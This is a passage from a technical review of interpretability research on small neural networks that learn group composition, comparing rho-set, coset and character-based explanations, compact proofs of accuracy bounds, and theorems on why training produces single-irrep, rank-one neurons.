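| swap of neighbours, such as 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 |
| swap of the two ends, 1 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| two neighbour swaps, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 | 0 | 2 |
| full reversal, 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 | 0 | −2 |
| cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 | −1 | 0 |

A single swap of neighbours scores 3 and the swap of the two ends scores 0, although GCR would score them equally because they have the same character. The double neighbour swap also scores higher than the swap of the two ends, although it moves four objects instead of two. In the running example, the candidate $z = x$ corresponds to $g = y^{-1}$, a swap of neighbours, so it scores 3.

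The right answer's lead over its closest rival equals the smallest gap between any two of the $a_i$. Any other $g$ has to move at least one object up the ruler by at least that gap, and the total distances moved up and down are equal. Swapping the objects at the two closest marks gives a rival that trails by exactly that gap. This makes precise the earlier objection that the coset account doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones. With the values 4, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −4, the lead is only 0.1. If two of the $a_i$ are equal, a wrong answer ties with the right one. For a vector $a$ of given length, evenly spaced values give the largest lead.

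Sign neurons can increase the right answer's lead. Adding the sign character to the scores in the table raises the right answer from 4 to 5 and lowers the neighbour swaps from 3 to 2, because they are odd permutations. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then even permutations with a score of 3, so the lead grows from 1 to 2.

Wu and colleagues prove that no candidate scores higher than the right answer for this irrep, whatever $a$ is. Their proof also covers the five-dimensional irrep that comes from F20's six cosets. For other irreps they give a heuristic argument. At $g = e$, the ReLU is zero in the terms with $b = b'$, which contain the largest dot products and would otherwise lower the score the most.

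### From one direction to the character

The choice of $a$ also accounts for the difference between these scores and GCR's. Let $a$ point in a random direction in the four-dimensional space. Because the five vectors are evenly spaced, $|a_i - a_j|$ has the same average $c$ for all pairs of different objects. $S/5$ then averages $2c$, and each object that $g$ moves costs $c/2$ on average. If $g$ leaves $F$ objects in place, the average score is

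$$2c - \frac{c}{2}(5 - F) = \frac{c}{2}(F - 1) = \frac{c}{2}\,\chi(g)$$

Averaging over random directions gives exactly the standard character, up to scale, while any single direction gives something else. Equivalently, the score is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of $\rho(g)$. In GCR, the weights form the identity matrix, so the sum is the trace. A ρ-set circuit uses a different weight matrix, which depends on $a$. Wu and colleagues describe it geometrically as a hyperplane that separates the matrix of the right answer from the matrices of the wrong ones.

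For evenly spaced $a_i$, the scores are a rescaled version of those from the mirrored detectors in the previous section, so the standard character explains about 53% of their variance. The maximum over all possible $a$ is about 57%. In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 model from 2023, the standard character explained 58.8% of the variance and the sign character 25.9%. The standard character therefore explained about 79% of the variance not explained by the sign character, which is more than a circuit with one direction could achieve.

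The embeddings support the same conclusion. With a single $a$, the left inputs of all the standard neurons span only four dimensions, whereas the embeddings of the 2023 model contained all 16.

Several ρ-set circuits with different directions would explain both numbers. The model has 119 standard neurons, enough for four complete sets of 25, and four independent directions would give 4 × 4 = 16 dimensions. Adding the circuits' scores would also bring the total closer to the character. But Wu and colleagues found roughly the same direction in all of an irrep's neurons in the networks they could explain. Where the directions varied, they lay in a plane, which would give only 2 × 4 = 8 dimensions. The two groups used different training settings, which may have produced different solutions. Extracting $a$ from each neuron of the 2023 model would show whether it contains several circuits.

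### How the circuit appears in the weights

Wu and colleagues started from the finding that each neuron uses a single irrep. For a standard neuron in S5, this means that three 4 × 4 matrices describe its weights:

$$w_l(x) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho(x)A), \qquad w_r(y) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho(y)B), \qquad w_u(z) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho(z)C)$$

They fitted the 48 matrix entries by least squares, then looked for patterns in them, guessing from a known circuit for modular addition. They found that $C$ is close to a positive multiple of $BA$. All three matrices are close to rank one, so each is approximately a column vector times a row vector. $A$ and $B$ share a vector, the $a$ of the circuit.

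They next compared neurons. The vector $a$ was nearly constant across the irrep, and a clustering algorithm sorted the remaining vectors into tight groups. The centres formed ρ-sets, with every ordered pair present at equal total strength. A neuron's 48 numbers reduce to the shared vector $a$, a choice of one pair, and an overall scale for its inputs and its output.

The patterns within single neurons seem more general than the full circuit. Wu and colleagues report finding these patterns in every group they examined whose irreps are all real. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that training produces the same patterns in an idealised setting where neurons square their inputs. The coefficient matrices become rank one, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices.

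Having rank-one weights is a much weaker condition than Wu and colleagues' claim about ρ-sets, although Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, call the two "essentially, equivalent". Rank-one weights give a function of the form $a^\top\rho(g)b$, and any $b$ belongs to some ρ-set, possibly one with as many vectors as the group has elements. The rank-one condition doesn't require $b$ to have a non-trivial stabilizer or the network to include every pair.

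For a four-dimensional irrep and two inputs, Marchetti and colleagues' construction uses 64 units, each of which multiplies one entry of $\rho(x)$ by one entry of $\rho(y)$. All the weight matrices have rank one, yet the units together perform ordinary matrix multiplication, as in GCR. For most choices of coordinates, only the identity fixes the coordinate vectors, so the weights don't follow cosets. Identifying a ρ-set circuit therefore requires checking how the neurons combine.

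Wu and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the trained weights with the exact ones from their formula, using vectors they fitted to each trained network. The replacement lowered the loss in every S5 network without a known departure from the formula. This suggests that what the formula omits is mostly noise in these networks, though not necessarily in the ones they excluded. Without the fitting, a low loss would be weak evidence, since any good solution has one.

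### Three properties of a neuron's weights

In the two older descriptions, a neuron's function $f$ is irrep-sparse, with $f(g) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho(g)A)$, and coset-concentrated, meaning constant on the left or right cosets of a non-trivial subgroup. Wu and colleagues add a third property, calling $f$ a projected ρ-set if $f(g) = a^\top\rho(g)b$, where $b$ has a non-trivial stabilizer.

Every projected ρ-set also has the other two properties, since it is a combination of matrix entries of one irrep and is constant on the left cosets of the stabilizer of $b$. A neuron's left and right inputs follow cosets of conjugate subgroups because some group element $h$ sends $b$ to $b'$. If $H$ is the stabilizer of $b$, then the stabilizer of $b'$ is $hHh^{-1}$.

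A function can be irrep-sparse or follow cosets without being a projected ρ-set. The standard character is irrep-sparse but isn't a projected ρ-set, because it doesn't follow cosets. The function that is 1 on $H_5$ and 0 elsewhere follows cosets, but it equals $1/5 + b_5^\top\rho(g)b_5$, which mixes the trivial and standard irreps. Subtracting the constant $1/5$ leaves a projected ρ-set.

Wu and colleagues state that a function with both properties must be a projected ρ-set. To see why, suppose $f(g) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho(g)A)$ is constant on the left cosets of $H$. Then $\rho(h)A = A$ for every $h$ in $H$, so $H$ fixes every column of $A$. If all the vectors that $H$ fixes lie on one line, spanned by $b$, then $A = ba^\top$ for some vector $a$. This gives $f(g) = a^\top\rho(g)b$, as required.

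The argument fails without the condition about the line, which Wu and colleagues omit. Let $H$ contain only the identity and the swap $\tau$ of 1 and 2. In the standard irrep, $H$ fixes every vector in a three-dimensional space. The function $\tfrac12[\chi(g) + \chi(g\tau)]$ is irrep-sparse and constant on the left cosets of $H$, but its matrix has rank three, so it isn't a projected ρ-set.

The omission has little effect on their findings about S5. The condition holds for every non-trivial irrep and every subgroup of at least eight elements that fixes at least one nonzero vector in that irrep. Wu and colleagues also measured the rank of the matrices directly.

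For a single input function, the ρ-set description usually adds nothing to the two older observations combined. But the ρ-set circuit specifies which combination of matrix entries each ReLU receives, which GCR left open, and it relates the output weights to the input weights, which the coset account didn't. Unlike either older account, it also requires all the neurons to share $a$ and to cover every pair.

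### Groups with complex irreps

The circuit described so far applies to real irreps, which are the only kind that symmetric groups have. For other groups, Wu and colleagues rewrote complex and quaternionic irreps as real ones of twice the dimension. The fitted matrices then had rank two for complex irreps and rank four for quaternionic ones. Wu and colleagues speculate that for complex irreps the network uses the same circuit with complex numbers and keeps the real part.

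Modular addition may work differently, however. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yip and co-authors in which the neurons of one frequency approximate an integral over a single angle, instead of a sum over pairs. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ stand for the corresponding angles, the resulting score is proportional to

$$\left|\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\right|\cos(x + y - z)$$

The second factor is GCR's score. The first changes with the difference between the inputs, so their product isn't bi-equivariant. When the two angles differ by half a turn, the first factor is zero and the frequency gives every candidate the same score. The network needs other frequencies for those inputs, even when a single frequency would be enough under exact GCR.

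## How much of a network's accuracy can each explanation prove?

A complete explanation of a network should let us work out its accuracy without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test. It uses a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can make the bound uselessly low but never higher than the true accuracy. If the verifier also runs faster than trying every input, the record of its computation is a compact proof.

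Two trivial verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0%, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound on accuracy. The other runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it lets a verifier prove a lower bound close to the exact accuracy in less time than checking every input.

### The first test of the method

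Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. From this explanation they derived 102 proof strategies, which use it to different degrees:

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Mean accuracy bound |
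|---|---|---|
| brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| "cubic", which uses a little of the explanation | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| "sub-cubic", which uses all of it | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| the same without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs needed more understanding and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound also depended on the quality of the explanation. Some proofs replace the network's attention matrix with its largest component, and their bounds tended to be higher for networks in which that component was more dominant.

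The main obstacle was the part of each network that the explanation leaves out. A proof must allow for the largest error this part could cause. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that their network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became trivial. The group composition networks are easier in this respect because they have only one hidden layer.

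### Four steps to a bound

Wu and colleagues applied the method to group composition. Their verifiers work in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on its margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one.
3. Find an upper bound on the distance between the real and the idealised scores.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

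If $f$ is the real network and $\tilde f$ the idealised one, the distance for the pair $(x, y)$ is

$$\max_z \big|f(z \mid x,y) - \tilde f(z \mid x,y)\big| + \tilde f(xy \mid x,y) - f(xy \mid x,y)$$

The first term allows for a wrong answer scoring higher than it should, and the rest allows for the right answer scoring lower than it should. The right answer's lead in the real network is therefore at least the margin minus the distance.

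In the S5 circuit from the previous section, the right answer leads by 2 once the sign neurons are included. If every real score is within 0.3 of its ideal value, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so the real network must be right. If the errors might be as large as 1.2, the lead could disappear, and the verifier can't count that pair even if the network gets it right.

This is also why a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Its idealised network would be far from the real one, and step 3 measures that distance using the real weights.

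### Where the time saving comes from

Let $m$ be the number of neurons and $|G|$ the size of the group. Running the network on one pair takes about $m|G|$ operations, because each neuron contributes to the score of each candidate. Brute force repeats this for all $|G|^2$ pairs, which takes about $m|G|^3$ operations, or 221 million for S5 with 128 neurons. Steps 2 and 3 would take just as many if the verifier ran both networks on every pair.

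For the ρ-set account, step 2 takes almost no time. The idealised network consists of exact ρ-set circuits, so it is exactly bi-equivariant and has the same margin on every input pair. The verifier can compute the margin on one pair, such as $(e, e)$, and it holds for all 14,400.

Step 3 needs a different shortcut. If the output weights for candidate $z$ are slightly off, the resulting error in the score of $z$ is the dot product of two vectors of 128 numbers, the weight errors and the neurons' outputs, which is at most the product of their lengths. The verifier computes the greatest length of the weight-error vector over all $z$ once, and then computes only the length of the output vector for each pair. It treats errors in the input weights similarly and adds the largest error in the bias. This takes about $m|G|^2$ operations, or 1.8 million.

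The shortcut makes the bound looser. A dot product equals the product of the lengths only if the two lists point in the same direction. If one points in a random direction in 128 dimensions, the dot product is typically about 9% as large. So if the errors are random noise, the verifier may overestimate their effect on a score roughly tenfold.

The test needs a time limit. Without one, a copy of the network's weights could serve as the explanation. The distance would be zero, but step 2 would take the full $m|G|^3$ operations, because the copied weights do not show the verifier that different inputs behave alike.

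Step 3 also compares the two networks neuron by neuron, so a network that used different neurons to produce the same scores as the idealised one would get a poor bound.

### The results on S5

Wu and colleagues ran the verifiers on 100 networks trained on S5:

| Verifier | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| cosets | 0% | not reported |

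The operation counts differ by a factor of 120, but the ρ-set verifier was only about three times as fast. Fixed overheads probably matter a lot for a group this small. The saving should grow with the size of the group.

The 0.75 seconds also don't include finding the explanation. An automated procedure fits the irreps and ρ-sets to each network. Its clustering step is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the procedure several times per network and kept the explanation with the best bound, which is legitimate because every bound is valid. Compact proofs are useful here for testing explanations, but with the search included they are not yet a faster way to measure these networks' accuracy, which anyone can find in about two seconds.

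The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for most of the others, so hardly any were close to the mean of 50.4%. One likely reason is that the margin is the same for every input pair. If the distance doesn't vary much between pairs either, the pairs either all pass or all fail.

### The networks that don't fit

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds depart from the ρ-set account in one of two ways.

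In some networks, the vector $a$ differs between neurons of the same irrep. The proof of bi-equivariance relabels the vectors of the ρ-set, which leaves the sum unchanged only if $a$ is constant across those neurons. If $a$ varies, the scores can still depend on $x$ and $y$ separately after the relabelling. These networks also have a higher loss and larger weights than the others, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a worse solution.

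In others, some of the ordered pairs of vectors have no neuron. The relabelling fails here too, because it can move a pair that has a neuron onto one that doesn't. For some irreps, some missing neurons are unavoidable. The smallest ρ-set of the six-dimensional irrep of S5 has 20 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 400 neurons, but the hidden layer has only 128. Wu and colleagues speculate that such networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

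Together, the two departures affect 45 of the 100 networks. The mean bound for the remaining 55 is 91.7%, which contributes 50.4 percentage points to the mean over all 100, so the other 45 must have contributed almost nothing. The verifier therefore certified practically none of the networks where inspecting the weights had found a problem.

The search for departures from the ρ-set account began with the networks that had poor bounds, so 91.7% should not be read as the account's success rate. About ten of the 55 networks must have bounds below 95% despite having no known departure. Either the bound is too loose for them, or they differ from the account in a way the inspection missed.

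The departures are at least as common in the other two groups that Wu and colleagues tested:

| Group | Elements | Neurons | Share of table used for training | Networks with a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 120 | 128 | 40% | 45% |
| S4 | 24 | 64 | 80% | 48% |
| A5 | 60 | 256 | 40% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for some networks on each group, but missing pairs were much more frequent on S4 and A5 than on S5. They link this to the size of the ρ-sets relative to the group. S5 has 120 elements and a ρ-set of only five vectors, whereas A5 has 60 elements and a ρ-set of 12 vectors, the corners of an icosahedron. A shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation, since 256 neurons are enough for the icosahedron's 144 pairs. They had also doubled the width and reduced the weight decay for A5 to try to get complete circuits, but this made no significant difference.

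### What the zero for cosets means

The coset verifier receives a subgroup and a coset for each neuron. In principle this should save time, because a function that is constant on cosets needs checking only once per coset. But the coset explanation doesn't specify the values on the cosets, the output weights or the bias, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for them. The idealised networks it built had positive margins, but their distance from the real networks was always larger than those margins.

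The extra conditions that Wu and colleagues would need for a guarantee of perfect accuracy are that:

- each neuron's output weights are equal for all candidates outside its coset, and lower for those inside
- the output bias is zero
- the detectors are numerous and strong enough to single out every element of the group

The second condition fails in any network that uses the bias in its sign circuit.

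These results don't show that the coset account is false. Even in the networks where the ρ-set bound is close to 100%, the coset description of single neurons is correct, but the coset bound is still 0%. A vacuous bound can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is right but incomplete, or that the proof formalizes it badly.

The researchers concede that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary, and there is no formal procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They also wrote the verifiers for both their own account and its rival. A coset verifier from Stander and colleagues would be a fairer test, though it would probably have to specify the values and output weights, which would bring it close to the ρ-set account.

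A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a low bound is against it. It guarantees that, on every pair the verifier counts, the network's scores are close enough to the idealised circuit's for the right answer to score highest. By contrast, the causal interventions described earlier could have refuted the coset account, but gave it little support when they didn't.

### Why there is no bound for GCR

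Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations, but they describe a verifier only for the coset explanation. The other, GCR, doesn't explain the ReLU step, which makes a proof harder however one builds the idealised network.

One could build the idealised network from the three fitted matrices that describe each neuron's weights, and it would be close to the real network. But GCR doesn't restrict how the matrices of different neurons relate to each other, so the idealised network isn't guaranteed to be bi-equivariant, and step 2 would require trying every pair.

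Alternatively, the verifier could replace the whole hidden layer with exact matrix multiplication. The margin would then be easy to compute, since exact GCR is bi-equivariant. But the verifier would have to bound the difference between the ReLU layer's output and the exact matrix product, and GCR doesn't help with this. That difference might also be large, since the characters left much of the variance in the scores unexplained in most of the 2023 networks.

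So GCR has no score on this test, which is different from a score of zero. To score it, someone would first have to specify what each ReLU computes.

### Bounds on the loss

A network can be right on every pair and still be unsure of its answers, which shows up in its loss. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss as well and got nothing meaningful. Their simpler method starts from the guaranteed lead $M$ of the right answer, meaning the margin minus the distance. For S5, the loss on that pair is then at most

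$$\ln\big(1 + 119\,e^{-M}\big)$$

A lead just above zero certifies the answer, but it only guarantees a loss below $\ln 120$, or 4.79, the loss from uniform guessing. A lead of 1 guarantees 3.80, and guaranteeing 0.01 takes a lead of about 9.4. The other method, which bounds the overall difference between the two networks' scores and converts it into a difference in loss, did no better. The ρ-set account may therefore be good enough to prove that a network's answer is correct, but not how much probability the network assigns to it.

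### Can the method go beyond toy networks?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. The method is hard to apply because someone has to write a new proof by hand for each model and task.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove this bottleneck. A crosscoder describes a network's activations in many layers at once, using a single list of features. A standard procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any network that has a crosscoder. The paper outlines such a procedure, which goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error from the previous layer by as much as it can stretch its inputs, and then adds an error of its own.

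On small language models, this approach gave non-vacuous bounds for single layers but not for a whole model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In a model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature accounted, on average, for only about 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error also rose by about 20%.

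Other researchers prove more local statements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about a transformer's attention in a small neighbourhood of one input. These guarantees don't require reasoning about all inputs at once, but they don't bound a model's overall accuracy.

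Gross and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to replace the worst-case assumptions about unexplained noise with estimates of its typical effect. This might keep errors from compounding over many layers, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

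## Why does training lead to these solutions?

The ρ-set circuit describes trained networks but doesn't explain why training produces it. Most proofs on this question concern a slightly different network, in which each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring makes averages over the group easy to compute and lets a network multiply matrices exactly.

### Exact multiplication with squares

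Let $u$ be a neuron's contribution from $x$ and $v$ its contribution from $y$. Two squaring neurons with opposite output weights give

$$(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2 = 4uv$$

The squares cancel for any $u$ and $v$, leaving the product. The corresponding ReLU identity for the sign irrep holds only when each number is +1 or −1.

A short calculation extends this to matrices. For a real irrep $\rho$ of dimension $d$ and unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $b'$, set $u = b^\top\rho(x)a$ and $v = a^\top\rho(y)b'$. If $a$ runs over an orthonormal basis, meaning $d$ perpendicular unit vectors, the products add up to an entry of the matrix of $xy$:

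$$\sum_a b^\top\rho(x)\,a\;a^\top\rho(y)\,b' = b^\top\rho(xy)\,b'$$

If each pair of neurons has output weights $\pm b^\top\rho(z)b'$, and $b$ and $b'$ also run over a basis, the total is $4\chi(xyz^{-1})$, which is the GCR score. There are $d^3$ choices of the three vectors and two neurons for each, so the construction takes $2d^3$ neurons, or 128 for the standard irrep of S5. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the same construction, with the coordinate vectors as the basis, and the same count.

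A network can solve the task with a single vector $a$, provided that only the identity leaves $a$ in place. With one vector, the sum over $b$ and $b'$ is $4a^\top\rho(g)a$, where $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ as before. Since $\rho(g)$ preserves lengths, this sum is largest when $\rho(g)a = a$, which happens only for the correct answer, $z = xy$. For S5, 32 neurons are enough to do this.

Each pair's second neuron has the same weights as a neuron in the ρ-set circuit. The squaring construction works with any orthonormal basis. The ReLU circuit, however, needs vectors that the group permutes, because its proof relies on relabelling them.

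### The solution with the largest margin

Morwani and colleagues ask which squaring network has the largest margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer across all input pairs. They compare networks of equal size because scaling up the weights would increase the margin. To measure size, they treat each neuron's weights as a single vector, cube its length, and add up the results. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so a neuron can be split into several smaller copies without changing the network's output or size.

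Their theorem applies to groups whose irreps are all real, provided that

$$\sum_{\rho \neq 1} d_\rho^{1.5}\,\chi_\rho(g) < 0 \quad \text{for every } g \neq e,$$

where the sum leaves out the trivial irrep. Symmetric groups satisfy this up to S5, which only just passes (the sum is about −0.3 for a cycle of five). The hidden layer must also have at least $2\sum d_\rho^3$ neurons, which is 1,190 for S5. In every network with the largest margin, each neuron then uses a single non-trivial irrep, and each non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron.

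The theorem's proof determines the rank of the coefficient matrices, which isn't part of the theorem's statement. A neuron reaches the maximum only if its two input matrices have rank one and share a vector, and its output matrix is proportional to their product. Wu and colleagues found the same patterns in ReLU networks.

In the maximum-margin network that Morwani and colleagues construct, each character's weight is proportional to its dimension. On S5, the right answer then scores 119 and every wrong answer scores −1, up to a common factor. Because all 119 wrong answers tie, the network can't increase its margin by lowering the score of just one of them.

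This solution only partly matches what Chughtai and colleagues observed in 2023, although Wu and colleagues write that it must match. In both, each neuron uses one irrep, but the theorem requires all six non-trivial irreps, and Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 model learned only two. The theorem doesn't cover that model, because it had 128 neurons instead of 1,190 and was trained with ordinary weight decay, which penalises squares instead of cubes.

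The link to training is also indirect. As the size penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the network that minimises the penalised loss approaches the maximum, but gradient descent might not find that network. In an experiment on S5 with squaring neurons and the cubic penalty, the trained network did approach the predicted margin, and each neuron ended up in a single irrep. For addition modulo 71, Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty. Its neurons typically had about 90% of their Fourier power at one frequency, compared with almost 100% for squaring neurons under the cubic penalty.

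### What a neuron gains by specialising

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes how a network with squaring neurons trains on the full multiplication table. Each neuron's three functions start in random directions, and training changes their directions but not their lengths. A small fixed factor keeps all the scores close to zero at this stage.

When the scores are close to zero, the network gives every candidate almost the same probability. To a good approximation, reducing the loss then means raising the right answer's score relative to the average score across candidates. Each score is a sum over neurons, so under this approximation each neuron trains independently of the others.

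Let $A_\rho$, $B_\rho$ and $C_\rho$ be the matrices that describe the neuron's left, right and output functions in the irrep $\rho$. For real irreps, the lead that the neuron gives the right answer over the average candidate, averaged over the whole table, is

$$2\sum_{\rho \neq 1} \frac{1}{d_\rho^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_\rho^\top B_\rho A_\rho\big)$$

This is the paper's energy functional up to a constant factor, and training increases it. The leftover squares $u^2$ and $v^2$ average out. The three functions contribute only where they use the same irrep, because matrix entries from different irreps are perpendicular.

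The formula multiplies three matrices together, so its value is larger when a neuron's weights are concentrated. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all the same diagonal matrix of length 1, with $r$ equal nonzero entries. Each entry is $1/\sqrt r$, so the trace of $ABC$ is $r \times r^{-3/2} = 1/\sqrt r$. This is 1 for rank one, 0.71 for rank two and 0.5 for rank four. Dividing the weights equally between two irreps of the same dimension also reduces the total to 0.71. The same effect therefore favours both a single irrep and rank-one matrices.

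Morwani and colleagues maximise nearly the same expression for each neuron, but weight some wrong answers more than others. They need those weights because the unweighted maximum is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the representation. On S5, a sign neuron can therefore reach twice the value of a standard neuron. If every neuron reached the overall maximum, they would all compute the sign, and the network would fail.

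Gradient training avoids this because every non-trivial irrep has its own peaks. Each neuron climbs to a peak it can reach from its random starting point, and that peak may not be the highest.

### Why almost every start leads to one irrep

The 2026 theorem says that, with probability one over the random start, each neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). Its three matrices become rank one, and for a real irrep each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two:

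$$C \propto BA, \qquad A \propto B^\top C, \qquad B \propto C A^\top$$

The proof has to rule out every other point at which the energy is stationary:

| Stationary point | Can a neuron end up there? |
|---|---|
| negative energy, or zero energy with only the trivial irrep | only if, at the start, its three functions have components of exactly equal size in every irrep |
| zero energy with a non-trivial irrep | no, this is a strict saddle |
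| positive energy with several irreps or a higher rank | no, this is a strict saddle |
| positive energy with one irrep and rank one | yes |

The first row follows from how the sizes of the components change. If the energy stayed negative, any difference in size between the three functions' components in an irrep would grow exponentially. The functions have fixed lengths, so this growth can't continue forever. The energy can therefore stay negative only if the differences are exactly zero from the start, which has probability zero.

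A strict saddle is a stationary point from which the energy curves upward in at least one direction. A neuron can converge to one, but only from certain starting points. The paper extends an earlier result about gradient descent to show that the set of these starting points has zero volume, so a randomly initialized neuron will not start at one of them.

The main non-commutative example in the paper's experiments is a group of 21 elements, the maps that send $t$ to $mt + c$ modulo 7 with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 4. It has a pair of complex three-dimensional irreps, a case that does not arise in symmetric groups. Each of the 20 strongest neurons converged to one conjugate pair of irreps. Their matrices approached rank one, with the second singular value shrinking towards zero relative to the first, and the network reached 100% accuracy.

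The convergence proof uses the approximate loss, in which the neurons are independent. For any fixed length of time, the true training path stays close to the approximate one if the output factor is small enough. But the theorem proves convergence in the limit of infinite time, which this result does not cover. Because the neurons are independent in the approximate loss, the theorem also can't explain why neurons in the ReLU networks share a vector $a$ or cover every ordered pair.

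A second theorem shows that when the directions are afterwards frozen and a common output factor grows, the loss falls below any $\epsilon$ in a time proportional to $|G|/\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that a very wide network already ranks the right answer first on every pair. The paper proves this for some commutative groups and relies on experiments for the rest.

### Stronger results for commutative groups

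In a commutative group, every complex irrep is one-dimensional, so the matrices are single complex numbers. These automatically have rank one, and the alignment condition requires only that the output's phase equal the sum of the two input phases.

For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, the paper also derives what all the neurons compute together. It assumes that both inputs use the same embedding. In a very wide network, the neurons spread evenly over the non-trivial irreps and over all phases, and the scores become

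$$f(z \mid x,y) \propto 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[z = xy] + \mathbf{1}[z = x^2] + \mathbf{1}[z = y^2] + \text{constant},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, when adding 5 and 20 modulo 113, the right answer 25 scores 2, the doubles 10 and 40 score 1, and everything else scores 0. The two false peaks come from the leftover squares $u^2$ and $v^2$. They never overtake the right answer.

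The paper also proves that two parts of the process are each exponentially fast in isolation, but the proof doesn't cover both happening at once. A neuron that starts with a single irrep quickly aligns its phases. If a neuron starts with aligned phases and several irreps, the irrep with the largest initial component suppresses the others.

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) studies how neurons combine, again for commutative groups and squaring neurons but with a squared-error loss. Tian defines two ways to build a larger network from two smaller ones. Addition places their hidden layers side by side. Multiplication creates a neuron for every pair of neurons, one from each network, and multiplies the pair's Fourier coefficients to get the new neuron's coefficients.

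Adding and multiplying networks is useful because the loss depends on the weights only through certain sums over neurons, and these sums add or multiply along with the networks. In a perfect network, some of the sums are 1 and others are 0. If two small networks each have a different one of the required zeros, their product has both, and any sum that equals 1 in both networks is still 1 in the product.

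In this way, Tian builds perfect networks from pieces of two and three neurons, with either 2 × 2 = 4 or 2 × 3 = 6 neurons per frequency. (The width condition in Morwani and colleagues' theorem for modular addition amounts to eight neurons per frequency.) He reports that about 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found with weight decay match these constructions exactly. This is unusually direct evidence about how trained neurons combine, but it covers only squaring networks on commutative groups. He also argues that training favours solutions with few neurons, which counts against memorising the table, since his memorising network needs $|G|^2$ neurons.

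### Learning one irrep at a time

Marchetti and colleagues analyse how neurons coordinate when a network learns any finite group. Their network receives a sequence of elements and outputs their product. When the sequence has two elements, each neuron squares its input and may add a linear term. The network trains on every possible sequence with a squared-error loss, starting from vanishingly small weights.

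With such small weights, a neuron hardly affects the output until it suddenly grows. Before that, its weights turn towards the direction that best reduces the remaining error, which aligns the neuron with a single irrep. Neurons that have already grown then adjust together to minimise the loss. As the network adds one irrep (or conjugate pair) at a time, the loss falls in steps separated by long plateaus.

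When the inputs are one-hot vectors with their average subtracted, the score that determines which irrep the network learns next is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$ for real irreps. The energy above depends on dimension in the same way, but in this theory the dependence sets the order of learning, so low-dimensional irreps come first.

If enough neurons for the same irrep become active together, minimising the error makes them multiply matrices exactly. Their leftover squares cancel, and they output the component of the right answer that belongs to that irrep. The proof guarantees this with $12d^3$ neurons, or 768 for the standard irrep, which is six times the 128 in the construction above.

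This account assumes that each neuron stays in its irrep while it adjusts. Marchetti and colleagues don't prove this for the full network, but in their experiments it holds more closely as the starting weights get smaller.

Marchetti and colleagues also replaced the polynomial with other activation functions on cyclic groups. ReLU networks learned the irreps in a similar order. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, learned several irreps at once when composing two elements, which they attribute to the lack of a squared term in tanh's expansion around zero. This supports the view that the squared part of an activation causes the network to learn irreps one after another. However, their argument applies only to smooth functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

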